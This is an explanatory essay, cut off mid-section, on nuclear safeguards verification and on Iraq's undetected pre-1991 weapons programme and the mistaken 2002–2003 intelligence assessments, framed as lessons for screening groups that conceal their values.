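# Verifying Concealed Intentions: Missed Violations and False Accusations in Arms Control, and Their Lessons for Screening Rival Values

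## What do arms inspectors check, and how can they be wrong?

Arms control verification checks whether a state is keeping a promise to limit or give up weapons. Inspectors visit sites, measure materials and compare the results with the state's own account. Intelligence services watch from outside, and governments decide how to respond. A *missed violation* means judging that a state is complying when it is secretly in breach, and a *false accusation* means judging that it is in breach when it is complying. Iraq is a well-known example of both. Its large secret nuclear weapons programme went mostly unnoticed before 1991, and in 2002–2003 several governments reported Iraqi weapons that no longer existed.

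Some groups may misstate their values to qualify for a share of the long-term future's resources. Anyone screening them would face the same two errors as arms inspectors, missed violations and false accusations, with far less to measure. Arms control is one of the few fields where both errors have happened on a large scale and investigators have studied the causes afterward.

### The bargain behind the inspections

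The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) came into force in 1970. It counts the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. In return, those members keep the right to civil nuclear energy, and all members, including the five nuclear-weapon states, promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

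The members without weapons also accept *safeguards*, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA (2022) stresses in its safeguards glossary that its duty to check covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare.

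The bargain permits much of what a weapons builder needs. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a study for the US Congress, describes nuclear power as "dual-use", meaning it has both peaceful and military uses. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that splits most readily. Enrichment plants raise that share, modestly for most power reactors and much further for a bomb, and the same centrifuges can do both jobs. Reactors also create plutonium in their fuel, which a reprocessing plant can extract for new fuel or for a weapon. An inspector can therefore conclude very little from finding a centrifuge hall, and has to check whether the plant is doing what the state says it does.

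### How a routine inspection works

The state goes first. Soon after its safeguards agreement takes effect, it sends the IAEA a *declaration*, its own account of its nuclear material and the design of its facilities. Plant operators divide each site into zones where they can measure everything that enters and leaves, and they keep a ledger for each zone. From time to time they stop and measure what is physically there. The gap between ledger and stock is "material unaccounted for":

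material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

At a typical power reactor, fuel comes in countable assemblies, so the gap between recorded and measured material should be zero. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, it almost never is, because material clings to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. Inspectors there should compare the gap with the size of gap that honest error would produce.

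Inspectors then test the operator's figures. They check the books against the state's reports, count and weigh items, point radiation detectors at them and send samples to a laboratory. They rarely measure everything. The IAEA glossary gives a formula for how many items to pick at random:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, D is the number a cheat would have to empty to collect a given amount, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors will tolerate. Suppose a store holds 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kg would have to empty four cans. To have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, inspectors must test 44 cans; for a 50% chance, 16 will do. (This assumes that they recognise an emptied can when they test it.)

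Cameras and seals cover the periods when nobody from the agency is present. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container, but does little to stop them. If it is intact, inspectors can often rely on their last count instead of measuring again. A broken seal doesn't prove that anyone took material, since workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency, so inspectors have to measure the material again to find out.

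When figures disagree, inspectors ask the operator and the state to explain. If the discrepancy has an innocent explanation, the inquiry ends. If nobody can explain it, it may become an "anomaly", a category that also includes refused access and tampering with the IAEA's equipment. Each year the IAEA draws a conclusion about every state with a safeguards agreement and reports it to its Board of Governors, which is made up of member states. The agency cannot force a state to grant access, but it can refer a dispute to the UN Security Council, which has that power.

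### How much, and how soon

No inspectorate can account for every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA plans around a *significant quantity*, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20% uranium-235). Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

Some specialists think these thresholds are far too high. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, cites an earlier proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the thresholds for material directly usable in weapons to about an eighth of their level. The group estimated that a technically skilled state could produce a 20-kiloton explosion, about the size of the Nagasaki bomb's, from 3 kg of plutonium.

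Detection also has to come in time to be useful. The timeliness goals that Cochran quotes from the glossary of that period were:

- one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been through a reactor;
- three months for the same materials inside used fuel;
- one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation first, such as low-enriched uranium.

The agency allowed itself more time in states where it had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity. It based the goals loosely on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Cochran points out that a one-month goal looks odd when the estimate for plutonium already in metal form is seven to ten days. He adds that even a month leaves too little time for diplomacy to stop a state that has decided to go ahead. He also reports that tight budgets and reluctant member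 states kept inspections less frequent than the goals implied.

A clean result means only that inspectors found no sign of a diversion of about this size within about this period. A patient state could take the same amount more slowly, as the Office of Technology Assessment notes, although slowing the diversion also has some value.

### Correct but incomplete

Suppose a state declares ten drums of uranium in a warehouse. Inspectors open all ten, and the contents match the paperwork. The declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it lists is true. Now suppose the state has an eleventh drum in a barn fifty kilometres away. The declaration is still correct, but it is not *complete*, and inspectors can't find the eleventh drum by checking the first ten more carefully.

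Checking that a state's declaration is complete means looking in places the state has not declared, and routine inspections were never designed for that. They give inspectors access to agreed points in declared facilities and to the records kept there. The IAEA can request a "special inspection" elsewhere, but the state must agree to it. Iraq exploited this gap before 1991. Part of the response was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement based on a 1997 model text, which gives the agency more information and wider access.

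Inspecting declared items sometimes reveals that a declaration is incomplete. North Korea made its declaration in 1992, and over the next two years inspectors' findings contradicted it. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, North Korea could not satisfactorily explain the contradictions and refused a special inspection of undeclared facilities. This method depends on hidden activities being physically connected to declared ones. A separate programme with its own materials and buildings might leave no trace in the items inspectors check.

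Inspectors can prove a violation by finding one hidden drum, but however many empty barns they search, they can't rule out another drum elsewhere. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that compliance "can never be established definitively", and the IAEA offers credible assurance rather than certainty.

### Objects, activities, capabilities and intentions

A verdict on compliance may concern objects (is the plutonium in the can?), activities (is the plant enriching uranium beyond the declared level?), capabilities (how quickly could this state build a bomb?) or intentions (does it intend to build one?). The evidence for each of these is weaker than for the one before.

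Inspectors can observe objects directly. They can also watch activities or infer them from physical traces. Dust wiped from a surface can show what kind of uranium someone processed there, and instruments on a research reactor can show whether it has run harder than declared. Inspectors have to do some interpretation, but they are checking a physical fact.

Assessing capabilities already requires inference. The physicist Panofsky (2007), in *Capability versus intent*, argued that the performance of known facilities gives a measure of technical capability. That seems right for a plant inspectors know well, but estimating how quickly a whole state could build a weapon requires assumptions about its skills, its stocks and any undiscovered sites. Even a declared plant's capacity can be uncertain. Cochran quotes the MIT specialist Marvin Miller's judgement that the IAEA could not then verify a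 centrifuge plant's true capacity. An operator could understate it and enrich extra uranium between visits.

Intentions are harder to verify. Panofsky wrote that intent is largely "in the eyes of the beholder". He thought that, without direct intelligence, inspectors have to infer it from a state's motives for wanting a bomb, and from whether its civil programme makes economic sense and needs its own supply of enriched uranium or plutonium. These clues are weak evidence. For example, Japan had built up some 40 tons of plutonium under a fuel programme that he considered uneconomic, but he treated the stock as left over from earlier planning rather than as evidence that Japan wanted weapons.

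The safeguards system deals with this partly by giving inspectors an easier task than judging intent. In the IAEA glossary, diversion includes removing material from peaceful activities "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that anyone wanted a bomb. When the agency's analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, they consider what is technically plausible without judging whether the state intends to try.

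The IAEA words its results with the same restraint. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that, for 2024, the IAEA concluded that the items it safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan had remained in peaceful activities. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and almost everyone believes Israel has them. The conclusion is consistent with this because it covers only particular items, not each state's wider aims. Whether inspectors could ever judge the purpose of a permitted activity is a separate, harder question.

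### How the two errors arise

Each error has a statistical counterpart in the accounting. A "false alarm" occurs when material appears to be missing but isn't, and a "non-detection" occurs when material is missing but the figures look normal.

A reprocessing plant that Cochran treats as pilot scale handles 80 tonnes of used fuel a year. About 1% of that fuel, or some 800 kg, is plutonium. The IAEA glossary gives the expected uncertainty of the balance at such a plant as 1%, or 8 kg, which is one significant quantity. If inspectors accept a 1% false-alarm rate, the typical rate given in the glossary, an honest plant would trigger the alarm only once in a hundred years of operation. The alarm then sounds when about 19 kg appears to be missing. If the state takes 8 kg over the year, the chance of an alarm is only about 9%. Lowering the threshold to 8 kg raises that chance to 50%, but an honest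 plant would then set off the alarm about one year in six.

This calculation assumes one balance a year, normally distributed errors and no other evidence. Inspectors also have seals, cameras and knowledge of the plant's design, and the Office of Technology Assessment warns that judging safeguards by measurement precision alone underrates them. It admits that the value these other methods add is very hard to quantify.

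A false alarm also starts an inquiry before anyone is accused, and inspectors may find the missing plutonium stuck in a pipe. It becomes a false accusation when somebody decides that no innocent explanation remains. That judgement is often about capabilities or intentions as much as about how much material is missing.

An international inspectorate works openly, with access the inspected state has agreed to, and reports what it can support. It depends heavily on what member states choose to share for clues about hidden sites. A national intelligence service, by contrast, can use informants, intercepted messages and satellites without asking permission, and its own government expects it to estimate intentions. That government then decides what to say in public and whether to impose sanctions or go to war, and it may rely on some findings and disregard others.

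Each of these bodies can be wrong while another is right. By Panofsky's account, the United States was declaring in 2007 that Iran had a nuclear weapons programme, while the IAEA had found neither evidence of one nor conclusive evidence against one. The disagreement over Iraq in 2003 was sharper: national intelligence services and their governments asserted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, while IAEA inspectors in the country reported no evidence that it was.

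## How was Iraq's nuclear weapons programme missed before 1991?

Before 1991, inspectors and intelligence services both missed most of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Iraq had belonged to the NPT since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre twice a year without finding a violation. During the 1980s Iraq spent more than $1 billion secretly trying at least five ways of enriching uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. Foreign governments learned the scale of this work only after Iraq lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait and had to let inspectors go wherever they wanted.

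### From a French reactor to a secret programme

Iraq acquired a Soviet research reactor in 1959 and built it at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. Pauly's chapter *Sanctions with Inspectors* (2025), which draws on captured Iraqi records, traces the interest in weapons to about 1973. Saddam Hussein, then second-in-command, told a group of scientists to explore the full nuclear fuel cycle, which includes the steps that can yield bomb material. In 1976 Iraq bought a larger research reactor, usually called Osirak, from France. Saddam took power in 1979 and ordered work on a weapons option. His scientists heard only that he wanted the programme to take a more "strategic" direction, which they understood to mean nuclear weapons.

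Israel bombed the Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, shortly before it was due to start up. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the reactor was. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, reports that Iraqi scientists had put its maximum output at 2 kg of plutonium a year. Unofficial French estimates were about twice as high and Israeli ones about four times as high. Osirak could have produced a significant quantity of plutonium in one year by the Israeli estimate, or in four by the Iraqi one. Albright, who took part in the later inspections, thinks Iraq meant either to make plutonium there secretly or to copy the reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that Osirak was meant to teach Iraqi scientists the skills they would need for a later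 reactor outside safeguards.

After the strike, Iraq looked for a replacement reactor but could not buy one. It began a secret project to build its own, and in late 1981 it also decided to enrich uranium. Anything outside safeguards was to stay strictly secret, and Saddam told the scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies. The attack and the war with Iran also ended Iraq's cooperation with European nuclear firms, according to *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (The Independent, 2021), so there were soon fewer outsiders around to notice anything.

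It is harder to say how far the strike caused the weapons programme. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) concludes that it triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, who ran the enrichment work, told inspectors that it could not have gone ahead without the attack. Ynetnews quotes another Iraqi nuclear scientist, Khadduri, as saying that until then "we were only dabbling". But Iraqi scientists had some reason to present their work as a response to Israel, and Saddam's 1979 order shows that he was interested before the strike. Still, the firm decisions, the money and the secrecy all came after it.

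Progress was slow. Iraq first separated uranium isotopes in January 1986, and by 1987 it had a group at Tuwaitha dedicated to building a bomb. It later told inspectors that it had formally decided in 1988 to make nuclear weapons, and that the first was due in the summer of 1991.

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of the weapons industries, ordered a crash effort to build a bomb within six months. The enrichment plants were far from ready, so the plan was to use the highly enriched uranium in Iraq's research-reactor fuel, all of which was under IAEA safeguards. The allied bombing of January 1991 stopped the work.

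### What inspectors could see at Tuwaitha

Every strand of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha, which the IAEA had been inspecting for years. Rich Hooper, an IAEA statistician who joined the 1991 inspections, describes the place in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from a US government laboratory. It had hundreds of buildings. Before 1991 inspectors had access to four locations there:

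- the Soviet research reactor;
- a second French reactor, which ran at almost no power;
- a store for fresh fuel;
- a small pilot plant for making fuel.

In *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, Thorne (1992) estimates that these areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. After 1981 the Iraqis also built an earth bank more than 30 metres high around the whole complex to protect it from air raids. Demetrius Perricos, who led the first inspection of 1991, recalls that inspectors had not known what was going on behind it.

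An inspector who came in, say, April 1988 would have counted the reactor fuel and checked it against the books, and everything would have matched. But a routine visit gave the inspector no right to walk into the physics building, where Perricos's team later came across huge magnets. (The Iraqis said they were for physics experiments.)

The inspection timetable also helped Iraq. Jacques Baute, who worked on Iraq for the IAEA from the 1990s, says that inspections took place each April and November, so Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other purposes between visits. *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists, describes how Iraq did so on a small scale. It irradiated material in the safeguarded Soviet reactor and extracted about five grams of plutonium from it in a laboratory at Tuwaitha. That is less than a thousandth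 of a significant quantity, but Iraq did it in three runs, and the IAEA learned of them only when Iraq declared them in July 1991.

The crash effort was a more serious test because it involved declared fuel, which inspectors did count. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* lists about 26 kg of highly enriched uranium from Russia and France, and reports that Iraq intended to divert it after the routine inspection of November 1990. If the six-month effort that began in mid-August had kept to schedule, Iraq would have had a bomb by mid-February 1991, about two months before inspectors were due back to count the fuel. But the work ran months late, so an inspection in April would probably have found fuel missing before the bomb was ready, provided that Iraq let the inspectors in.

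### The presumption of good faith

The inspection system rested on the assumption that a state that had joined the treaty would keep its word. Findlay's *Transforming IAEA Safeguards Culture* (2021), a study of how the agency's staff thought about their work, describes a widespread belief that no state would deliberately break its commitments, least of all by running secret nuclear plants alongside its declared ones. According to Findlay's 2022 article in *Pursuit*, a University of Melbourne magazine, the reasoning was that a government that wanted the bomb would hardly bother to join the treaty and negotiate inspections.

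This was less naive than it sounds now. Inspections were already an unusual intrusion on sovereign states, and before Iraq nobody had caught a member in a major violation. But the clean record was weak evidence, because inspectors had looked only at what states chose to show them, and a state that wanted to cheat had good reason to use material or sites it hadn't declared. Findlay reports that Roger Howsley, after a week of meetings of the IAEA's safeguards advisory group, asked his boss at British Nuclear Fuels who would ever divert *declared* material, and that the boss tapped him on the head and told him he would understand eventually.

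Other rules made the assumption hard to revise. The IAEA could not officially use press reports, intelligence or the findings of private groups to judge a state's compliance. By the late 1980s, Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor on suspicion, journalists had reported Iraqi nuclear smuggling, and Saddam had spoken publicly about his nuclear ambitions, yet the agency gave Iraq no extra scrutiny. It also assigned inspectors according to how much nuclear material a country had. As the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out, much of the effort therefore went to Japan, Germany and Canada, and the IAEA's statute forbade it to discriminate between members, so it could not concentrate on the more worrying ones.

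### Home-made magnets and foreign centrifuges

Iraq's two most successful enrichment methods differed greatly in how visible they were from abroad. The leading method, electromagnetic separation, uses very large magnets to sort lighter uranium atoms from heavier ones. The United States had used it in the Manhattan Project, its wartime bomb programme, then abandoned it for a cheaper process and declassified much of the technology. Iraqi engineers could work from published literature and make the main equipment themselves. A Yugoslav firm did have a contract to build the first production plant, at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. But Baute says that secrecy was the priority and that hardly anyone outside the core group seems to have known of the effort.

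Iraq could not make centrifuges alone. These machines separate the atoms by spinning uranium gas at high speed. In 1987 a group of scientists moved from Tuwaitha to a separate site and began work on centrifuges under Hussein Kamil. Kamil's organisation put them in touch with German businessmen who were already supplying Iraq with conventional arms and missile technology, and the businessmen put them in touch with German centrifuge experts. Albright considers this help, given mostly between 1988 and 1990, the key to the group's steady progress. It also required orders and shipments, and it meant that foreigners knew about the project. Baute calls these traces "footprints" and says that anyone who had looked at open sources in the late 1980s would have seen clear signs that Iraq was interested in centrifuges.

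So an investigator who followed the purchases would have found the centrifuge project, the less advanced of the two efforts. This would still have been valuable, because Iraq would have had to explain why it hadn't declared the project, but it might not have led the investigator to Tarmiya.

### What American and Israeli intelligence knew

Israeli agents noticed Iraq's nuclear intentions as early as 1974, and Time's *Attack* reports that they obtained engineering blueprints for the entire Osirak reactor. Yet Pauly finds that Israeli intelligence was unaware of Iraq's progress during the 1980s and first heard of the secret enrichment programme in 1989. The difference probably has much to do with where the equipment came from. Osirak was a French product, with suppliers, contracts and shipping dates in Europe, where Israeli saboteurs damaged its core in 1979. A magnet that Iraqis had designed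 and built in Iraq gave Israeli agents far fewer opportunities.

Another reason, Braut-Hegghammer suggests, is that bombing a nuclear site can give outsiders a false sense of security. American analysts do not seem to have been falsely reassured at first. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), a classified assessment, they judged that the strike had set Iraq back significantly but had probably not changed its long-range nuclear ambitions. They were right about Iraq's intention, but they and their successors did not know about the buildings and machines.

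By the time of the war, US and allied intelligence had greatly underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme. According to FAS, the prevailing view in early 1990 was that an Iraqi bomb programme was unlikely to succeed before 1995 without significant foreign help. In November 1990 US intelligence agencies, which had not detected a coordinated weapons programme, put the likely date in the late 1990s. The allied target list contained two nuclear sites when the bombing began in January 1991, but inspectors eventually found more than twenty. One site that was not bombed was Furat, which produced centrifuges. A Pentagon spokesman said in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) that the allies had mistaken it for an ordinary industrial plant.

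Some governments had hints about the centrifuge purchases. Baute says that if they had passed the hints on, the IAEA could have pressed Iraq for answers before the war. Governments were reluctant to give intelligence to an international body, partly because doing so might reveal how they had obtained it.

### The discovery in 1991

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which set the terms of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare and give up all material usable in nuclear weapons, along with the related equipment and sites. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time without notice, interview anyone, demand any document and use any technology they found useful. Baute calls these "dream conditions" and doubts that a state would ever grant them unless forced to.

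In its first declaration, on 18 April, Iraq denied having any weapons-usable nuclear material, although the IAEA had been counting Iraq's highly enriched reactor fuel for years. A second declaration on 27 April listed the material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a plant that produced uranium concentrate. It left out the enrichment plants and the weapons laboratories.

The first team of inspectors arrived in mid-May. Bombs had wrecked Tuwaitha, and Thorne writes that some buildings showed signs of further demolition after the raids. Someone had burned records and scattered rubble from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work. The team located most of the safeguarded fuel, some of which the Iraqis had moved during the bombing and buried in pits on farmland. Iraq said that Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the inspectors saw rows of identical electrical cabinets and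 signs of an enormous power supply there, which made little sense for such a factory. They took photographs but went home without proof of an enrichment programme.

The proof came from people who knew what to look for. Perricos remembers a veteran of Oak Ridge, where the United States enriched uranium during the war, sorting the Tarmiya photographs into two piles at the IAEA's offices in Vienna. The veteran said that one pile showed a large hall for the first round of enrichment and the other a smaller hall for enriching the uranium further, the same layout they had used at Oak Ridge. Around the same time, reconnaissance pictures showed that the Iraqis had dug up large disc-shaped objects near Tuwaitha and taken them away as soon as the first team had left.

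The second team went to look for the discs in late June. Guards at a military camp kept the inspectors out for three days, and by the time they got in, the discs were gone. A few days later the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While they argued at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving at the back. Two more drove through village markets to intercept it and caught up with nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying parts of the magnets, some only half covered. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors managed to photograph the convoy.

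On 7 July, under threat of further Security Council action, Iraq handed over a new declaration. In it, Iraq admitted to enriching uranium by electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical methods and to separating plutonium. The declaration also listed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported to the IAEA. But Iraq maintained that it had complied with the NPT and still denied having worked on a weapon.

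That denial lasted until the autumn. In September an informant's tip led the sixth team to two buildings in central Baghdad where Iraq was temporarily storing papers from the weapons project. On 23 September Iraqi officials took back most of the documents the team had seized, kept them for about six hours and, by their own later account, removed those of the weapon-design group. From 24 to 28 September they held the team in a car park because the inspectors refused to leave without the documents they had found at that site. Television crews broadcast the stand-off around the world. The papers the team brought out included a progress report on nuclear weapon design, and payrolls and organisation charts that showed the project's size. In October Iraq admitted to weapons research, and a week later it conceded that Al Atheer, which it had described as a materials centre, also served the weapons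 project.

Unlimited access did not produce these results alone. The first team had the same legal rights as the sixth and came back with questions. Later teams did better because governments now told them where to look and lent them specialists who could interpret what they found. Even so, the inspectors learned of the crash effort only in August 1995, after Hussein Kamil had defected and Iraq had handed over more than 500,000 pages of hidden documents. (In the summer of 1991 Iraq was also secretly destroying weapons and records, which later made its disarmament hard to prove.)

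### How close Iraq was to a bomb

The estimates vary mainly because they concern different routes.

| Route | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor fuel (the crash effort) | Iraq aimed for early 1991; summer to the end of 1991 at the earliest was more realistic | Albright |
| Electromagnetic plant at Tarmiya | First 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium in 1992 at the earliest, or in 1993 or later without low-enriched uranium to start from | Albright |
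| Centrifuges | Still a few years from a plant producing 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year | Albright |
| The whole programme, had Iraq not invaded Kuwait | A weapon probably some time in the 1990s | Braut-Hegghammer and Gudrun Harrer, cited by Pauly |

The first estimate is for a nuclear explosive device. The IAEA team judged that a warhead small enough for one of Iraq's missiles would have taken considerably longer. The Tarmiya dates depend on the plant working well, which Albright doubts because it was already at least a year behind schedule and its equipment had persistent problems. The IAEA found no sign that Iraq had built a weapon or produced more than a few grams of weapons-usable material of its own.

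Braut-Hegghammer's description of Iraq in 1991 as "on the threshold" of a weapons capability is therefore fair for the crash effort, which could have produced a single device from imported fuel. It seems too strong for a steady supply of bomb material made in Iraq, because the plants for that might well have needed until the mid-1990s, which is not far from the American forecast of early 1990. The forecasters' worst mistakes were about the size of the programme, the number of sites and the possibility that Iraq would take the fuel that inspectors were guarding.

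### Who was to blame

Pauly quotes Mohamed ElBaradei, who later headed the IAEA, comparing the agency of those years to "a beat cop with a blindfold". People who know the system well disagree about who kept the agency from seeing more.

Baute disputes the criticism that the IAEA failed in Iraq. He argues that the whole international community had misunderstood what verification needed, and that the inspectors carried out the task states had given them. Rudolf Rometsch, the first head of the IAEA's safeguards department, likewise recalled that the 1970 negotiations left a dogma, "if not a taboo", against looking for secret facilities, and that the agency designed its inspections accordingly. The Office of Technology Assessment also found that member states had never given the IAEA the political support or the money to search for hidden plants.

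The case against the IAEA begins with the standard safeguards agreement, whose wording covers *all* nuclear material in peaceful use. During negotiations, South Africa proposed limiting the checks to declared material, but the proposal failed because a state could then cheat by leaving material off its declaration. Findlay reports that when the lawyer Laura Rockwood joined the IAEA in 1985, she was surprised that even its legal office assumed that safeguards concerned only declared material and that special inspections could not be used to investigate suspected secret work. Myron Kratzer, a former US official, reportedly asked her later what people hadn't understood about the word "all".

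Nobody has fully explained how the practice became so much narrower than the text. Findlay thinks the word "diversion" played a part, because it suggests moving material away from a declared site, whereas much of Iraq's secret uranium had never been on any list. Engineers also liked working with things they could measure, and the growing number of plants under safeguards kept them busy. Hooper discussed the question for a couple of weeks with David Fischer, who had long experience of the agency, and concluded that there was no answer.

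The legal argument seems stronger on whether the IAEA could have asked more questions. It could have requested a special inspection elsewhere at Tuwaitha, and although Iraq was free to refuse, a refusal would itself have been a warning. Baute is more convincing on how much the questions would have achieved. He thinks the agency could have established that something was going on, even without new rights, but would have seen only part of it. It was most likely to miss the electromagnetic programme, which American and Israeli intelligence had also missed for most of the decade, though they worked under none of the IAEA's restrictions.

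## Why did the 2002–2003 assessments report weapons Iraq did not have?

By 2002 American and British intelligence analysts knew how much their predecessors had missed in Iraq, and they made the opposite mistake. In September the British government told the public that Iraq possessed banned weapons and was producing more. In October US agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In fact Iraq had stopped its nuclear work in 1991 and destroyed its chemical and biological stocks at about the same time. The IAEA, whose inspectors returned in November, did not share the error about nuclear weapons.

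### The estimate and the dossier

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgement that US intelligence agencies produce together. Senator Richard Durbin requested one on Iraq on 9 September 2002, while Congress was debating military action. The agencies had three weeks to write it, although an estimate usually takes several months. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's report, the agencies had never before written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes.

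The table compares the main findings, which the government later declassified as *Key Judgments* (2002), with those of the Iraq Survey Group, which searched Iraq for weapons after the March 2003 invasion. The survey group's findings come from *Case Study: Iraq* (Robb–Silberman Commission, 2005). President George W. Bush appointed the commission to find out why the agencies had been so wrong.

| Subject | What the agencies judged in 2002 | Confidence and dissent | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
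|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq was rebuilding its programme and was likely to have a weapon by 2007–2009 | Moderate; the State Department dissented, and the Energy Department rejected the main evidence but accepted that Iraq was rebuilding | Iraq had not tried to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so had decayed |
| Biological | Iraq had weapons, mobile production plants and a larger programme than before 1991 | High; no published dissent | Iraq had apparently destroyed its stocks in 1991–1992; no evidence of mobile plants |
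| Chemical | Iraq had restarted production and probably held 100 to 500 tonnes of agent | High; no published dissent | Iraq had destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of production since |
| Missiles | Some could fly beyond the UN's 150 km limit | High | The agencies were right |

The survey group recovered only chemical munitions from before the 1991 war. It interviewed 30 of the roughly 60 key scientists from the old chemical programme, and all denied doing any such work since 1990. But the group judged that Saddam had never given up the idea of making chemical weapons again once sanctions ended, and that he was still interested in nuclear ones. The agencies were therefore wrong about the weapons, even though objects are normally the easiest thing to verify, but closer to the truth about Saddam's intentions. They had hardly any direct observations of weapons and had inferred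 that they existed largely from his past behaviour and what they thought he wanted.

The dissents in *Key Judgments* were limited, and no agency disputed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The State Department's intelligence bureau believed that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means, but it saw no compelling case that he had a comprehensive programme. The Air Force's intelligence director doubted that Iraq's new drones were mainly for spreading chemical or biological agents, because their small size suggested reconnaissance.

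The US government also published an unclassified version in October, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, but the public text dropped "We judge that" and left out the agencies' admission that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes. The Robb–Silberman Commission blames a muddled process for the lost caveats. Officials had started a public paper for the White House in May, before any classified estimate existed, and later tried to make the two documents match.

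Prime Minister Tony Blair presented the British dossier to an emergency session of Parliament on 24 September 2002. *Report X Marks the Spot* (Herring and Robinson, 2014) reviews the inquiries that followed. The Intelligence and Security Committee, which conducted one of them, concluded that the dossier should have reported how uncertain the intelligence was.

### The aluminium tubes

The main evidence for a nuclear programme was Iraq's attempt to buy aluminium tubes. In early 2001 US agencies learned that Iraq was trying to import large numbers of tubes, 81 millimetres wide, made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. UN rules forbade Iraq to have tubes of this alloy more than 75 millimetres wide, because they could serve as centrifuge rotors. CIA analysts concluded that Iraq wanted them for that purpose, and most agencies called the attempt "compelling evidence" of a revived enrichment effort.

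Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. Its engineers had copied an 81-millimetre rocket from an Italian model, the Medusa. In 1996 Iraq had declared to inspectors that it made this rocket from tubes of the same alloy, and those tubes had exactly the same dimensions, including wall thickness. The Energy Department, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, circulated details of the rocket's tubes in August 2001.

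The tubes were also a poor choice for centrifuges. Tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory showed that a machine built from them could enrich uranium, but a prototype Iraq had built with German help before 1991 could do four to five times as much work. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 of the weaker machines to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was trying to buy enough tubes for about ten times that number. Energy Department analysts pointed out that no country secretly seeking a bomb had run so many centrifuges, and State Department analysts thought the size of the order suggested the tubes were for rockets.

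Analysts rejected the rocket explanation partly because the people responsible for checking it did not do so. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which was supposed to be expert in conventional weapons, judged it "highly unlikely" that the tubes were for rockets. Its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, and the center later conceded that light rockets typically use the alloy the tubes were made of. In early September 2002 a CIA officer suggested obtaining the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. Its analysts considered Iraq's own explanation a cover story.

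Even afterwards, it was puzzling that Iraq had demanded very precise tubes from abroad while accepting cruder ones made at home. The Iraq Survey Group put this down mostly to bureaucracy and fear, with engineers under pressure tightening the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate. In 2002 the agencies agreed only that the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge, but many analysts treated this as evidence that Iraq meant to use them in one. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee was more careful. It thought the tubes would suit a centrifuge after some modification, but noted that there was no definitive intelligence linking them to a nuclear programme.

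### The uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a deal between Iraq and Niger for yellowcake, a concentrated form of natural uranium. One included the purported text of an agreement for 500 tons. Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had in fact travelled to Niger in 1999. By his own account, he went to invite Niger's president to Iraq.

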